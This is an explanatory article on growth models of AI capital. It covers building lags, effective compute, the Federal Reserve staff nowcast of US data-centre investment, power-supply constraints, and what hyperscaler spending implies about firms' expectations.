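# Economic growth models of AI hardware and data-centre investment

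## Capital stocks, building delays and growth rates

Economic growth models of AI hardware describe how fast an economy can build the machines that run AI. They belong to growth theory, which studies how output rises when people invest part of it in equipment, buildings and knowledge. Growth theory became relevant to AI once researchers found that AI systems improve fairly predictably with the amount of computation that goes into them. Progress then came to depend on paying for and building chips, data centres and power supplies.

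These models yield growth rates for several things that are easily confused. Economic growth is the rise in yearly output. Compute, the computing capacity for training and running AI, measured in operations per second or per year, can grow many times faster than the economy. The range of tasks that AI systems can do follows compute only loosely. Imports are one reason compute can grow faster than output. In the US national accounts, buying an imported server adds nothing to output, although the server adds as much to American compute as a US-made one. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, calculate that technology investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after they subtracted imported equipment.

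### What AI capital consists of

The most expensive items are the AI chips, whose thousands of cores carry out in parallel the matrix multiplications needed to train and run a model. Manufacturers package the chips with memory, mount them in servers and stack the servers in racks. The data centre that holds the racks consists of land, a building, electrical systems, cooling and fast networking. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that deploying one modern rack, with 72 AI chips and 36 conventional processors, costs about $4.5 million. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the server rack itself, and the remaining $1.5 million or so pays for everything that houses, powers and cools it.

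Chip factories, known as fabs, are further up the supply chain and cost tens of billions of dollars each. A model that covers only data centres takes the supply of chips as given. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from the research institute Epoch AI, counts chips, fabs and data centres together as capital for computing, so the time needed to build a new fab limits how quickly supply can respond to a surge in demand. *GATE* gives this time as 1.6 to 2.2 years from construction to production.

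### From yearly investment to the stock in use

Carpinelli and colleagues count $245 billion of capital expenditures by large technology companies in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first three quarters of 2025, including some spending on things other than AI. These figures are flows, meaning amounts spent over a period. Computing capacity depends on the capital stock, which is the equipment and structures in use at a given moment.

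Depreciation is the share of the capital stock lost each year to wear or obsolescence. *GATE* uses a rate of about 30 per cent a year for computing hardware, far above that of ordinary capital, because chips fail and better ones make them uncompetitive. This rate is debatable because owners can move older chips to less demanding work. If companies spend a steady $300 billion a year on such hardware, the dollar value of the stock climbs towards $1 trillion and levels off there, since replacing the 30 per cent lost each year then takes the full $300 billion. Compute may still rise, because each replacement chip does more operations per dollar than the one it replaces.

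New capital also arrives late. The building lag is the time between committing resources to new capital and the capital's first useful output. With it, the stock changes according to

dK/dt = I(t − τ) − δK(t)

Here K(t) is the capital stock at time t, in dollars, and dK/dt is its rate of change, in dollars a year. I is gross investment, the dollars that investors commit each year. The building lag is τ (tau), in years, so I(t − τ) is the investment committed τ years ago that comes into use today. The depreciation rate is δ (delta). If the lag is 18 months and investors double their commitments today, the stock in use is unaffected for 18 months.

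### Growth when all output goes back into capital

The simplest model for studying the effect of a lag has a single good that serves as both output and capital. Each dollar of capital yields *a* dollars of output a year, so a capital stock of *K* yields *aK*. The number *a* is the inverse of the capital-output ratio, which is the value of capital needed to produce one dollar of output a year. Doubling capital doubles output, even with no more workers. This strong assumption fits a fully automated economy, where AI and robots can do all the work that people now do, but it fits no present economy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, put US capital in 2019 at about $70 trillion and output at about $20 trillion a year. Those figures imply an *a* of about 0.29, though human workers contributed to that output.

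Now let the economy reinvest everything and let nothing wear out. Investment I(t) equals aK(t), and the accumulation equation shrinks to

dK/dt = aK(t − τ)

Try a solution that grows at a constant rate, K(t) = K₀·exp(gt), where K₀ is the stock at the start. The left side becomes g·K₀·exp(gt) and the right side a·K₀·exp(gt)·exp(−gτ). Divide both by K₀·exp(gt) and what remains is

g = a·exp(−gτ)

The unknown g appears on both sides of the equation, so one finds it by trial and error. There is only one solution, since the left side rises with g while the right side falls. Fabbri, Faggian, Federico and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control in Infinite Dimensional Spaces and Economic Modeling*, derive the same equation, with a taken net of depreciation, and interpret its root as both the economy's highest attainable growth rate and its interest rate. The interest-rate interpretation can be used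 to check the growth rate. A dollar of capital ordered today brings in a dollars per year forever, starting τ years from now. At interest rate g, that income is worth a·exp(−gτ)/g today, which equals one dollar when the formula holds.

If a is 0.8 a year and there is no lag, g is also 0.8, and the doubling time (0.69 divided by the continuous yearly growth rate) is about 10 months. A half-year lag lowers g to about 0.59, and a two-year lag lowers it to about 0.38, so the economy doubles every 1.8 years. The table also covers a one-year lag and an economy whose capital is twice as productive.

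| Building lag | g when a = 0.8 | Doubling time when a = 0.8 | g when a = 1.6 | Gain in g from doubling a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 10 months | 1.60 | 100% |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 14 months | 0.98 | 65% |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 17 months | 0.75 | 54% |
| 2 years | 0.38 | 22 months | 0.54 | 44% |

The last column matters most for AI. Much of the argument about explosive growth concerns how high a, the productivity of automated capital, could go. But when the lag is long, further rises in productivity add less and less growth, and cutting the lag becomes the better way to speed growth up. The faster the economy grows, the larger the existing stock will be by the time a new factory opens, and the smaller the factory's proportional contribution. In the formula, a 1 per cent rise in a lifts g by only 1/(1 + gτ) per cent. With a two-year lag, even a tenfold rise in a, from 0.8 to 8, raises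 g only from 0.38 to 1.03.

Two of the simplifications overstate growth. If people reinvest only a share s of output and consume the rest, sa replaces a. If existing capital wears out at rate δ while new capital is being built, the condition becomes g + δ = a·exp(−gτ). With 30 per cent depreciation, a figure for computing hardware that is too high for an economy with many buildings, the growth rate in the example with the two-year lag falls from 0.38 to about 0.22.

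Current returns on AI equipment are also a poor guide to the *a* in the growth formula. A rack cannot make another rack on its own, so *a* has to cover all the capital that takes part in producing more capital, including mines and power stations. At the cloud prices that Carpinelli and colleagues collected, the $4.5 million rack rents for between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year, or about 1.5 to 2.2 dollars a year for each dollar of capital. Those figures also assume full use at prices quoted during a shortage of compute.

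### How much capital is unfinished during a boom

In a growing economy with a building lag, a good part of what investors have paid for is not yet working. Let commitments grow at rate g, and again leave depreciation out. Everything committed in the last τ years is unfinished, and adds up to I(t)·(1 − exp(−gτ))/g. Everything older is in use, and adds up to I(t)·exp(−gτ)/g. Dividing the first sum by the second gives

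unfinished capital ÷ installed capital = exp(gτ) − 1

If commitments double every year and projects take 18 months, the ratio of unfinished to finished capital is 2 to the power 1.5, minus 1, or about 1.8. Of every $2.80 committed so far, only $1 is in working data centres. The rest is in building sites, part-built substations and chips on order. If investors stopped ordering, the installed stock would still nearly triple over the following 18 months, before depreciation. The compute in use therefore understates how much capacity is already on the way, and revenue during the boom is a poor guide to what the finished capital will earn.

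Depreciation raises the ratio of unfinished to installed capital because it reduces installed capital but not unfinished projects. At 30 per cent a year, it raises the ratio from 1.8 to about 2.6. The timing of payments lowers the ratio if only money already spent is counted. The formula counts a project at its full value from the day of commitment, but builders pay as they go. If they spread payments evenly over the 18 months, the money spent on unfinished projects is about 0.76 times installed capital. Anyone who compares a figure for unfinished data centres with the formula needs to know whether the figure counts announcements or money spent.

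### Three ways to represent slow building

The equations so far assume that every project takes exactly τ years to build and then works at full capacity. In 1871 Jevons wrote about the time that capital takes, but Fabbri and colleagues credit Kalecki (1935), in *A Macrodynamic Theory of Business Cycles*, with the first study to connect building time with swings in the whole economy. Kydland and Prescott (1982), in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*, brought the idea into modern macroeconomics with a model fitted to post-war US data. They assumed that all capital takes four quarters to build, which they called a compromise because a factory takes longer than a refrigerator.

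Bambi (2015) proves in *Time-to-build and the Capital Structure* that a single average lag can replace several separate ones under certain conditions. In his model, firms can substitute between kinds of capital with different lags. The long-run path matches that of an economy with one kind of capital, provided that that capital's lag is the average of the separate lags, weighted by each kind's share in production, and that its productivity is suitably adjusted. AI capital allows less substitution, because extra chips cannot make up for a missing power connection, but the average is still a fairly good approximation. Suppose that a third of a data centre's cost goes on structures and power, committed two years ahead, and two-thirds on servers, committed six months ahead (both lags are illustrative round numbers). If the two must be combined in fixed proportions, growth at a = 0.8 is about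 0.47, compared with 0.49 under a uniform one-year lag. The error increases with the growth rate, which is one reason to track the lags in many sectors at once, as Binder's input-output model does.

Projects of the same kind also vary in duration. *Distributed Delay Systems with Oscillations in the Time Histories* (2025) reports the argument that nobody can estimate one exact delay, so a realistic model should use a distribution of project durations. *Bifurcations in economic growth model with distributed time delay transformed to ODE* (2020) replaces the fixed delay with a distribution in a Kalecki-type model, and recovers the fixed delay as a limiting case. The growth formula changes only slightly, with the average of exp(−gT) over all durations T replacing exp(−gτ).

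Erdil and Besiroglu use a version of this in which completed investment is a moving average of past investment, with weights that fade exponentially. This assumes that many projects finish quickly and a few take years. If m is the average duration, the growth rate g solves g + mg² = a, where a is the growth rate without delays and already allows for saving. When m equals 1/a, growth is about 62 per cent of a. Their rough value for a is two-thirds a year, so this corresponds to an average delay of 18 months. They conclude that one can safely ignore the effect, because the uncertainty about productivity and saving is much larger.

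That conclusion depends on the shape of the distribution of delays. A fixed delay of the same 18 months would cut growth to 57 per cent, almost the same as in the exponential version, but the gap widens as capital becomes more productive. With a = 8 and an average delay of two years, the growth rate is 1.77 in the exponential version and 1.03 with a fixed delay. In the exponential version some projects finish almost at once, and a very fast-growing economy relies on those. No data centre or fab can be built in a week, so the fixed delay is probably more realistic at high growth rates, and the most useful figure to know would be the shortest feasible building time.

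An adjustment cost is the extra cost per unit of capital that arises when investment is scaled up quickly, because suppliers of scarce equipment raise prices or bring in less efficient capacity. In a model that uses adjustment costs instead of delays, as *GATE* does for compute, capital arrives immediately. Suppose a dollar's worth of capital costs 1 + mg dollars when the stock grows at rate g. An economy that reinvests everything then satisfies a = g(1 + mg), which is the same equation as for exponentially distributed durations. The two models are therefore indistinguishable under steady growth, but they differ when something changes suddenly. With an adjustment cost, investors can get more compute immediately if they pay enough, whereas with a fixed delay they must wait until τ has passed, whatever they pay. This difference matters a lot for forecasting data-centre construction over the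 next two years, but may not matter for estimating growth rates over decades.

The length of a project can also be a misleading measure of the lag that affects growth. Christiano and Todd (1996), in *Time to Plan and Aggregate Fluctuations*, point out that investment projects begin with a long period of drawing plans, arranging finance and getting permits, which uses few resources. In one older survey they cite, industrial projects took 22 months on average, including seven before construction began. Planning hardly slows steady growth if firms foresee the growth and plan for it, since little money sits idle in the meantime, but it does delay the response to a surprise. Paying in stages also reduces how much a long project slows growth. With spending spread evenly over two years, the economy with a = 0.8 grows at 0.48 instead of 0.38. Measured durations, such as those in the Federal Reserve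 staff model of data-centre construction, therefore need a note of when measurement starts and when the money is spent.

All these formulas describe steady growth, so they don't capture cycles. *Distributed Delay Systems with Oscillations in the Time Histories* recounts that both fixed and distributed delays can produce lasting cycles in business-cycle models where investment responds to output after a lag.

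### From dollars of capital to effective compute

The amount of computing that a dollar of capital buys changes over time. *GATE* uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its benchmark. The chip cost about $30,000 and performs some 3 × 10²² operations a year, or roughly 10¹⁸ per dollar, excluding the cost of the data centre around it. Later chips perform more operations per dollar. Better training methods also raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much AI performance a given amount of raw compute yields. Studies that *GATE* cites find that the raw compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every 9 to 16 months.

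Effective compute combines the two. It is compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

C = Q × S

Q is the raw compute in use, in operations a year. S is algorithmic efficiency relative to a starting date, when it equals 1. Effective compute is the product of Q and S, so its continuous growth rate is the sum of theirs. If raw compute doubles in a year and better algorithms halve the operations needed for a given result, effective compute quadruples, though the dollar value of the hardware may have grown by much less than a factor of two. This measure simplifies by reducing all algorithmic progress to one number, and *GATE* acknowledges that real improvements may be worth more at some scales of computation than at others.

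Building delays hold back the gains from better chips much more than the gains from better algorithms. Better chips increase only the compute that investors add from then on, and the chips must be made and the data centres built first. A better algorithm can run on every chip already installed, so effective compute can rise even in a year when no new data centres open.

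## The Federal Reserve staff model of data-centre construction

*Estimating Aggregate Data Center Investment with Project-level Data* (Brandsaas, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) forecasts total US data-centre investment using a commercial database that records when developers planned, started and finished each project. The growth formulas instead treat investment as one smooth flow with a single building lag. The paper is a preliminary study by Federal Reserve Board economists and does not represent the Board's views. Its model estimates monthly spending on announced projects, measured in dollars rather than compute. It does not model why companies build.

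### From plan to finished data centre

Every project begins in planning. Its owner then either starts construction or abandons it, and the model assumes that every project that breaks ground is finished. Total investment in month t is

I(t) = Σ Vᵢ/Tᵢ

where the sum runs over all projects under construction in that month. Vᵢ is the total cost of project i in dollars, including servers, and Tᵢ is the number of months from start to completion. Dividing one by the other spreads the cost evenly over construction. This is a compromise. On very large building projects, according to Census Bureau figures that Brandsaas and colleagues cite, builders typically do half the work by value in the first year and 90 per cent by the end of the second. Equipment goes in later.

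The model needs only an abandonment rate and two durations. The estimates come from US projects that the Dodge Construction Network, a data company, tracked between 2003 and September 2025.

| | All projects | Projects above $250 million |
|---|---|---|
| Share abandoned | 33% | 30% |
| Plan to start, average | 11 months | 15 months |
| Plan to start, median | 6 months | 9 months |
| Plan to start, slowest tenth | 26 months or more | 37 months or more |
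| Start to completion, average | 9 months | 20 months |
| Projects in the sample | 1,711 | 169 |
| Projects with a recorded construction time | 715 | 48 |

An earlier study of commercial buildings in general found that developers abandoned 46 per cent of plans, so they have been somewhat less likely to abandon plans for data centres than for offices and shops. A plan counts as abandoned if construction has not started after 48 months.

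Since bigger projects take longer to build, the model uses a fitted rule for construction time:

months = 19.15 + 2.15·ln(V)

with V in billions of dollars. A $1 billion project takes about 19 months, and each tenfold increase in cost adds about five months.

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs about $8.2 billion, two-thirds of it for computing hardware. At that cost, a $10 billion project buys roughly 240 megawatts. If the plan enters the database in January 2026, construction starts in December 2026, because the simulations apply the 11-month average wait to plans of every size. The fitted rule gives 24 months of construction, so the project is completed in December 2028, almost three years after the announcement. During construction, the developer spends about $415 million a month, or $5 billion a year.

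In January 2026 the project has a 67 per cent chance of going ahead, so its expected spending is about $278 million a month during construction, or $6.7 billion in total. In any single run of the model, however, the developer spends either the full $10 billion or nothing.

The relevant lag for steady growth is shorter than these three years, because the average dollar is spent only about a year before the data centre opens.

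### The check against the national accounts

The US national accounts have no single line for data-centre investment, so Brandsaas and colleagues estimate it as the sum of two parts. The first is spending on data-centre structures, which rose from about $10 billion in 2021 to an annual rate of about $40 billion in the first half of 2025. The second is an estimate of spending on servers and other equipment. They fit a trend to all business investment in computers from 2015 to 2022, extend it forward, and attribute any investment above the trend to data centres.

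This measure omits specialised software and servers that companies assemble themselves, and a surge in laptop purchases would raise it even if data-centre investment had not changed. The simulated series still follows it closely up to 2025. This is encouraging evidence for the three parameters, but most projects in that period were far smaller than recent ones. Plans recorded from 2019 to 2022 averaged $114 million each, compared with almost $2 billion for those recorded in the first nine months of 2025.

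### The forecast to mid-2026

Developers announced about $7 billion of data centres a year from 2019 to 2022, almost $300 billion in 2024, and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025. By September 2025, they had yet to start construction on over $1 trillion of planned data centres.

Brandsaas and colleagues run 1,000 simulations to turn these plans into a forecast. In each, they slightly vary the parameters, randomly choose which projects owners abandon, and add up the spending on the rest. Average investment, at an annual rate, rises from about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2024 to $180 billion a year later and $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. They call this a nowcast because it estimates investment that official statistics have yet to report.

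The middle 90 per cent of simulations range from $240 billion to $450 billion in that quarter. A few very large projects account for most of this spread. For example, if every project has a 67 per cent chance of going ahead, ten projects of $1 billion and one project of $10 billion both have expected spending of $6.7 billion. But the standard deviation is about $1.5 billion for the ten small projects, which are unlikely to all go ahead or all fail, and $4.7 billion for the single large one. The distribution of simulated totals has two peaks, depending on whether the largest projects, such as OpenAI's Stargate programme of giant data centres, go ahead. Most simulations fall around the higher peak because each project has a two-in-three chance of going ahead.

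The range leaves out the important risk that investors lose confidence in the returns to AI, which would lead many owners to cancel projects at the same time. The model simulates each project's outcome independently, so the average abandonment rate barely changes between simulations. In the historical data, the yearly rate varied between about 20 and 45 per cent. A rate of 45 per cent would reduce average investment by 18 per cent, from $370 billion to about $300 billion, before accounting for the uncertainty about individual projects.

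### Why 2027 depends on plans not yet made

New plans take 11 months on average to reach construction, so plans announced after September 2025 hardly affect investment before late 2026, but their effect grows every month from then on. A $2 billion project takes about 21 months to build, so projects of this size that are under construction in December 2027 must have entered planning between about May 2025 and January 2027. The database covers the first five months of that period, and the forecaster has to make assumptions about later plans.

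Brandsaas and colleagues project investment at the end of 2027 under three assumptions about how quickly new plans arrive. If plans arrive at a quarter of their 2024–2025 average pace, investment is about $360 billion a year. At the average pace it is about $610 billion, and at double that pace about $930 billion. Investment in the low case stays close to its mid-2026 level because work on older plans continues.

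The effect on economic growth differs much more between the cases, because growth depends on the change in investment. In the low case, data centres subtract about 0.2 percentage points from US growth in 2027 because spending, at $360 billion a year, is lower than the year before. In the high case, they add 1.2 points. These figures do not subtract imports. The economists estimate that only 44 per cent of the spending is domestic, made up of the 30 per cent of total spending that goes on structures and a fifth of the remaining 70 per cent, which goes on equipment made in the US. Subtracting imports reduces the contribution in the high case to about 0.5 points.

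### What the official figures for 2026 show

One can now repeat the national-accounts calculation for the second quarter of 2026, when the nowcast ends. *Private fixed investment* (2026), a table in the St Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, shows that business investment in computers rose from an annual rate of $325 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $406 billion in that quarter. Subtracting the 2015–2022 trend, which extends to about $185 billion by then, leaves roughly $222 billion for data-centre equipment.

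The figure for structures has to be reconstructed because the Census Bureau's monthly release includes data centres under offices. Business News This Week's *US Construction Spending Rebounds* (2026) gives data-centre construction in October 2026 as $105.2 billion at an annual rate, almost 94 per cent more than a year earlier. Contractor's *Nonresidential Construction Spending Rose 0.7% in October* quotes a trade association's economist as saying that data-centre construction had grown by at least 8 per cent in each of the previous five months, an annualised pace of 210 per cent. These numbers imply between $65 billion and $70 billion for the second quarter.

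Total data-centre investment in that quarter therefore came to about $290 billion, which is 22 per cent below the average nowcast of $370 billion but well inside the simulated range. The same method gives about $200 billion for the last quarter of 2025, slightly above the nowcast of $180 billion. Investment thus grew by nearly half in six months, while the nowcast doubled. The comparison is rough because the Census Bureau revised its construction series in 2026, as Engineering Inc.'s *New Data Signals Shift from Manufacturing to Digital Infrastructure* (2026) reports, and the national accounts are also subject to revision.

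Cancellations, delays and the model's assumption of even spending could each explain the shortfall. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, note that chips typically arrive at the end of construction. Suppose the developer of the $10 billion project spends two-thirds of the total on hardware in the last six months and spreads the rest evenly over the whole project. Spending in the first six months is then about $0.8 billion, compared with $2.5 billion in the model. When the number of projects is steady, this error largely cancels out because some projects are always near completion. But after a sudden surge in new projects, the model counts much of the equipment spending too early.

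Construction spending after June is more consistent with delayed projects than with mass cancellation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) shows private office construction, which includes data centres, rising from an annual rate of $115 billion in May to $146 billion in September. Structures made up about 23 per cent of data-centre investment in mid-2026, and Brandsaas and colleagues use a share of 30 per cent in their import calculation. A share between the two would imply total investment of $350 billion to $460 billion, based on October's construction. Their scenarios for the last quarter of 2026 range from about $410 billion to $530 billion. But some of the autumn increase must come from plans announced after September 2025, so it does not prove that the older plans survived.

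The capacity this spending adds is harder to estimate. At Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 million per megawatt, the mid-2026 rate of $290 billion a year pays for about 7 gigawatts of AI data centres annually. He also reports that the US had about 50 gigawatts of data-centre capacity installed and 36 gigawatts under construction. At $41 million per megawatt, those 36 gigawatts would cost almost $1.5 trillion, or five years of spending at the mid-2026 rate. Either much of that capacity is for cheaper, ordinary computing, or the count includes the full planned size of sites where builders have begun or finished only the first phase.

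### The lags that the model takes as given

The model takes its construction times from past projects, but there are two reasons to expect the largest projects to take longer. First, only 48 of the projects above $250 million have a recorded construction time, and these probably include too many quick ones because the number of large data centres has grown so recently. Second, shortages could slow construction. Brandsaas and colleagues mention signs of strain in land, labour, equipment, power and finance, but leave them out of the forecast.

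If shortages stretch the construction of the $10 billion project from 24 to 36 months, monthly spending falls from $415 million to $278 million. The total stays the same, so investment peaks lower and lasts longer. A longer wait before construction delays all of the spending. A project that waits more than four years to start construction counts as abandoned, even if the owner still intends to build it.

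Power is the most likely cause of such a wait. A data centre usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, while work on the electricity grid takes 5 to 10 years, according to Song, Kong and colleagues in *From Grid to Chip* (2026). They describe finished data centres that cannot open because they have no grid connection. They also cite International Energy Agency figures showing that average lead times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. In *AI for AI* (2026), Crosier, Onghai and Sircar report lead times of five to seven years for new gas turbines, which delays new power stations.

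| Project or equipment | Lead time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| First phase of Stargate in Abilene, Texas | 13 months to first power | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Chip factory | 1.6–2.2 years from construction to production | *GATE* |
| Typical large US data centre | 2 years from approval to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Data centre in Dallas | 2.5 years from planning to grid connection | Song and colleagues |
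| Data centre in Germany | 3.5 years from approval to first operation | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Gas turbines | 5–7 years | Crosier and colleagues |
| Data centre in Virginia | 7 years from planning to grid connection | Song and colleagues |
| Data centre in Amsterdam or Tokyo | 10 years from planning to grid connection | Song and colleagues |

The figures cover periods that start and end at different points. Those from Phillips-Robins and colleagues exclude early land permits and planning and include sites that generate their own power, which partly explains why their US average is so much shorter than the wait in Virginia.

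These lags can run at the same time, in which case the longest one determines when the compute comes into use. If a chipmaker starts building a factory on the day a developer gets approval for a data centre, both may be ready in about two years. If the chipmaker waits for orders, the two lags partly add up. A data centre that depends on a newly ordered gas turbine takes at least five years to come into use, even if the building is finished sooner.

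Developers therefore have strong reasons to avoid the queue. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs the owner of a 100-megawatt US data centre about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of its lifetime value, while a doubling of electricity prices would cost $441 million. Buying expensive power from on-site generators can thus be worthwhile if they are available sooner. Developers can also avoid the queue by using power flexibly. According to one analysis that Song and colleagues cite, the existing US grid could supply 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new users reduced their consumption at a few peak times. The long grid lags are a poor guide to the delay at any one site, though they matter more as developers use up the sites with spare power.

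### Why power investment can stop while demand grows

Even without long waits for turbines and transformers, high electricity prices may bring forth too few new power stations. Crosier and colleagues study this possibility in a stochastic model, meaning one with random events, based on the Texas grid. Ordinary customers initially use 55 gigawatts and data centres 8 gigawatts, at a wholesale price of $30 per megawatt-hour. The price then adjusts until demand equals supply:

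I·F₁(P) + X·F₂(P) = S

S is generating capacity, in gigawatts. I is the power ordinary customers would use at the original price, and X is the power data centres would use at that price. F₁ and F₂ are the fractions of I and X that remain at price P. Ordinary demand falls in a straight line as the price rises and reaches zero at $70, while data-centre demand falls more slowly and reaches zero only at $150.

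Ordinary demand grows by 3 per cent a year. Data centres open at random, about 26 a year, and add an average of 6 gigawatts of demand a year. When new power stations also open at random, at roughly the rates of 2015 to 2025, they add about 5.8 gigawatts of supply a year, and the average price after six years is $33, with a standard deviation of about $6.

In the central version of the model an investor decides how hard to work at building. More effort raises λ, the expected number of power stations completed per year, but costs increasingly more. With the quadratic cost that Crosier and colleagues use, the best choice is

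λ = Δv − ρ, or zero if Δv is smaller than ρ

Here Δv is the change in the value of the investor's expected future profits when one more power station opens, and ρ is the extra cost of the first bit of effort. Investment stops when another power station would add less than ρ to the value of the whole portfolio.

This can happen during rapid demand growth because the investor owns all the generating capacity. A new gigawatt earns money but lowers the price of everything the investor already sells. At the starting values, the equations imply that one more gigawatt reduces the price by about $0.66 per megawatt-hour. The new capacity would bring in about $29,000 an hour, but the existing 63 gigawatts would earn about $42,000 an hour less, leaving the investor about $12,000 an hour worse off before construction costs.

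Growth in data-centre demand gradually changes this calculation. After six years without new power stations, the price would be about $50, and an extra gigawatt would raise the investor's total income by about $22,000 an hour. So the investor builds once demand has outgrown supply by enough, then slows or stops as the new capacity lowers the price. Crosier and colleagues also construct an extreme case in which every addition to capacity reduces income by a fixed proportion, so the investor never builds, however fast demand grows.

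In the simulations, the price reaches $46 to $49 after six years, even though the investor builds at the most profitable rate. This is only slightly below the $50 reached with no building, and far above the $33 reached if construction continues at its historical pace.

This result depends heavily on the assumption of a single owner. A company without existing power stations would gain the $29,000 an hour while its competitors bore the loss, so it would build wherever that income covered its costs. Texas has many competing generators, but Crosier and colleagues leave that competition to later work. The six-year horizon also discourages building, because a power station that opens in year five earns money for only one year in the model, while a real one earns for decades. Some of the decline in investment towards the end of the simulations therefore comes from the horizon. The lack of a minimum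 construction time has the opposite effect, because effort today can produce a power station tomorrow.

Recent events give some support to the worry about slow supply. PJM, which runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, largely because of data centres. Its auction in July 2026 attracted only about 0.5 gigawatts of new capacity for that year. Supply responded weakly, but long equipment queues could explain this even if no owner was holding back. A study that Crosier and colleagues cite, however, found that real electricity prices fell between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest, because utilities with unused capacity spread their fixed costs over more sales. They reply that this evidence is a poor guide to a period in which spare capacity has run out.

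Data-centre owners could also remove much of the problem by contracting for new power stations directly. A fixed-price contract pays the generator the same price even when the market price falls. Electricity costs are generally less than 10 per cent of an AI data centre's revenue, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so owners can afford to offer attractive terms. Crosier and colleagues list long-term contracts among the extensions their model still needs.

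## Models of why firms invest in AI capacity

The Federal Reserve staff model starts from developers' plans and does not explain why they made them. Economists have offered three explanations. Firms may expect AI to become far more productive. They may be racing for a market that only a few can dominate. Or high share prices may help finance capital that only later earns enough to justify those prices. The explanations differ on how much of today's spending would continue if results disappointed.

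### What the largest firms spend

Five US companies account for most spending on AI infrastructure. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected their capital expenditures from company filings and forecasts, in billions of dollars:

| | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 285 |
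| Alphabet | 31 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 255 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 250 |
| Meta | 31 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 195 |
| Oracle | 5 | 7 | 21 | 65 | 105 |
| Total | 155 | 226 | 381 | 755 | 1,090 |

The 2026 total is out of date. In July, Amazon raised its planned spending to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Those two changes alone bring the total to about $795 billion. The 2027 column gives Wachter and Wachter's estimates, because no firm had issued formal guidance for that year.

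These totals cover whole companies worldwide, including Amazon's warehouses, which is one reason they far exceed the roughly $290 billion a year that went into US data centres in mid-2026. They leave out smaller builders such as Elon Musk's xAI and four specialist data-centre companies, which added about $38 billion in 2025.

The Bank for International Settlements reports in *Progress and peril* (2026) that AI investment is outpacing firms' earnings and free cash flow, so some firms have begun to borrow. Google had a cash flow of $165 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $185 billion on AI in 2026, according to *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026).

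### Inferring beliefs from spending

Wachter and Wachter assume that these firms know what they are doing, and ask what they must believe for the spending to break even. Their economy has an AI sector and a non-AI sector. Each produces

Y = z^(1−α)·K^α

where Y is yearly output, K is the capital stock and z is productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of output, which they set at one-third. Now and then a boom multiplies the AI sector's z by a factor B.

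Firms invest until the last dollar of capital earns just enough to cover the return that investors require, r, plus depreciation, δ:

α·(z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ

If the required return r is 15 per cent and depreciation δ is 25 per cent, which corresponds to a four-year chip life, the last dollar invested has to earn 40 cents a year to cover both. This condition depends on productivity z and capital only through their ratio, so a boom that multiplies z by B makes firms want B times as much capital. That multiple does not depend on the required return, provided the return stays the same.

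To find B, Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year in which spending only replaced worn-out capital. If $155 billion is 25 per cent of the stock, the stock K₀ was $620 billion. They then suppose that firms close the whole gap between actual and desired capital in the first year of the boom and replace what wears out in the following three:

total spending = K₀·(B − 1 + δ + 3δB)

Total spending from 2024 to 2027 is $2.452 trillion, which gives B ≈ 2.7 and a desired stock of $1.67 trillion. Only about $1.05 trillion of the spending enlarges the stock, and the other $1.4 trillion replaces depreciated capital.

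Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the timing is unrealistic, because three-quarters of the money is spent in 2026 and 2027 and the capital it buys has had less time to wear out. With 25 per cent depreciation, the yearly figures in the table add up to a stock of $2.16 trillion at the end of 2027, about 3.5 times the starting level. A model with standard adjustment costs would not fix the timing, because it predicts that investment jumps after a boom and then slows, whereas actual spending has accelerated. Building lags could explain the acceleration, since servers are installed at the end of a project. Growing optimism could also explain it, in which case a single boom before 2024 is the wrong description.

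The factor of 2.7 describes the productivity of the AI sector, not AI capability or effective compute. The effect on the whole economy is far smaller because the sector produced only about 3 per cent of output before the boom. In the model, this raises GDP by about 5 percentage points by 2030. That is still well above estimates that add up the tasks AI can do, such as Daron Acemoglu's figure, cited by Wachter and Wachter, of about 0.7 percentage points of productivity over ten years.

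They assume, rather than estimate, a 50 per cent chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. They choose 50 per cent because it expresses the greatest uncertainty about a yes-or-no event. This gives a 25 per cent chance of no further boom, a 50 per cent chance of one and a 25 per cent chance of two. The additional GDP growth by 2030 ranges from 5 to 58 points, and the AI capital stock afterwards from $1.8 trillion to $12.8 trillion. Most of the range therefore comes from an assumption about future booms that current spending cannot confirm.

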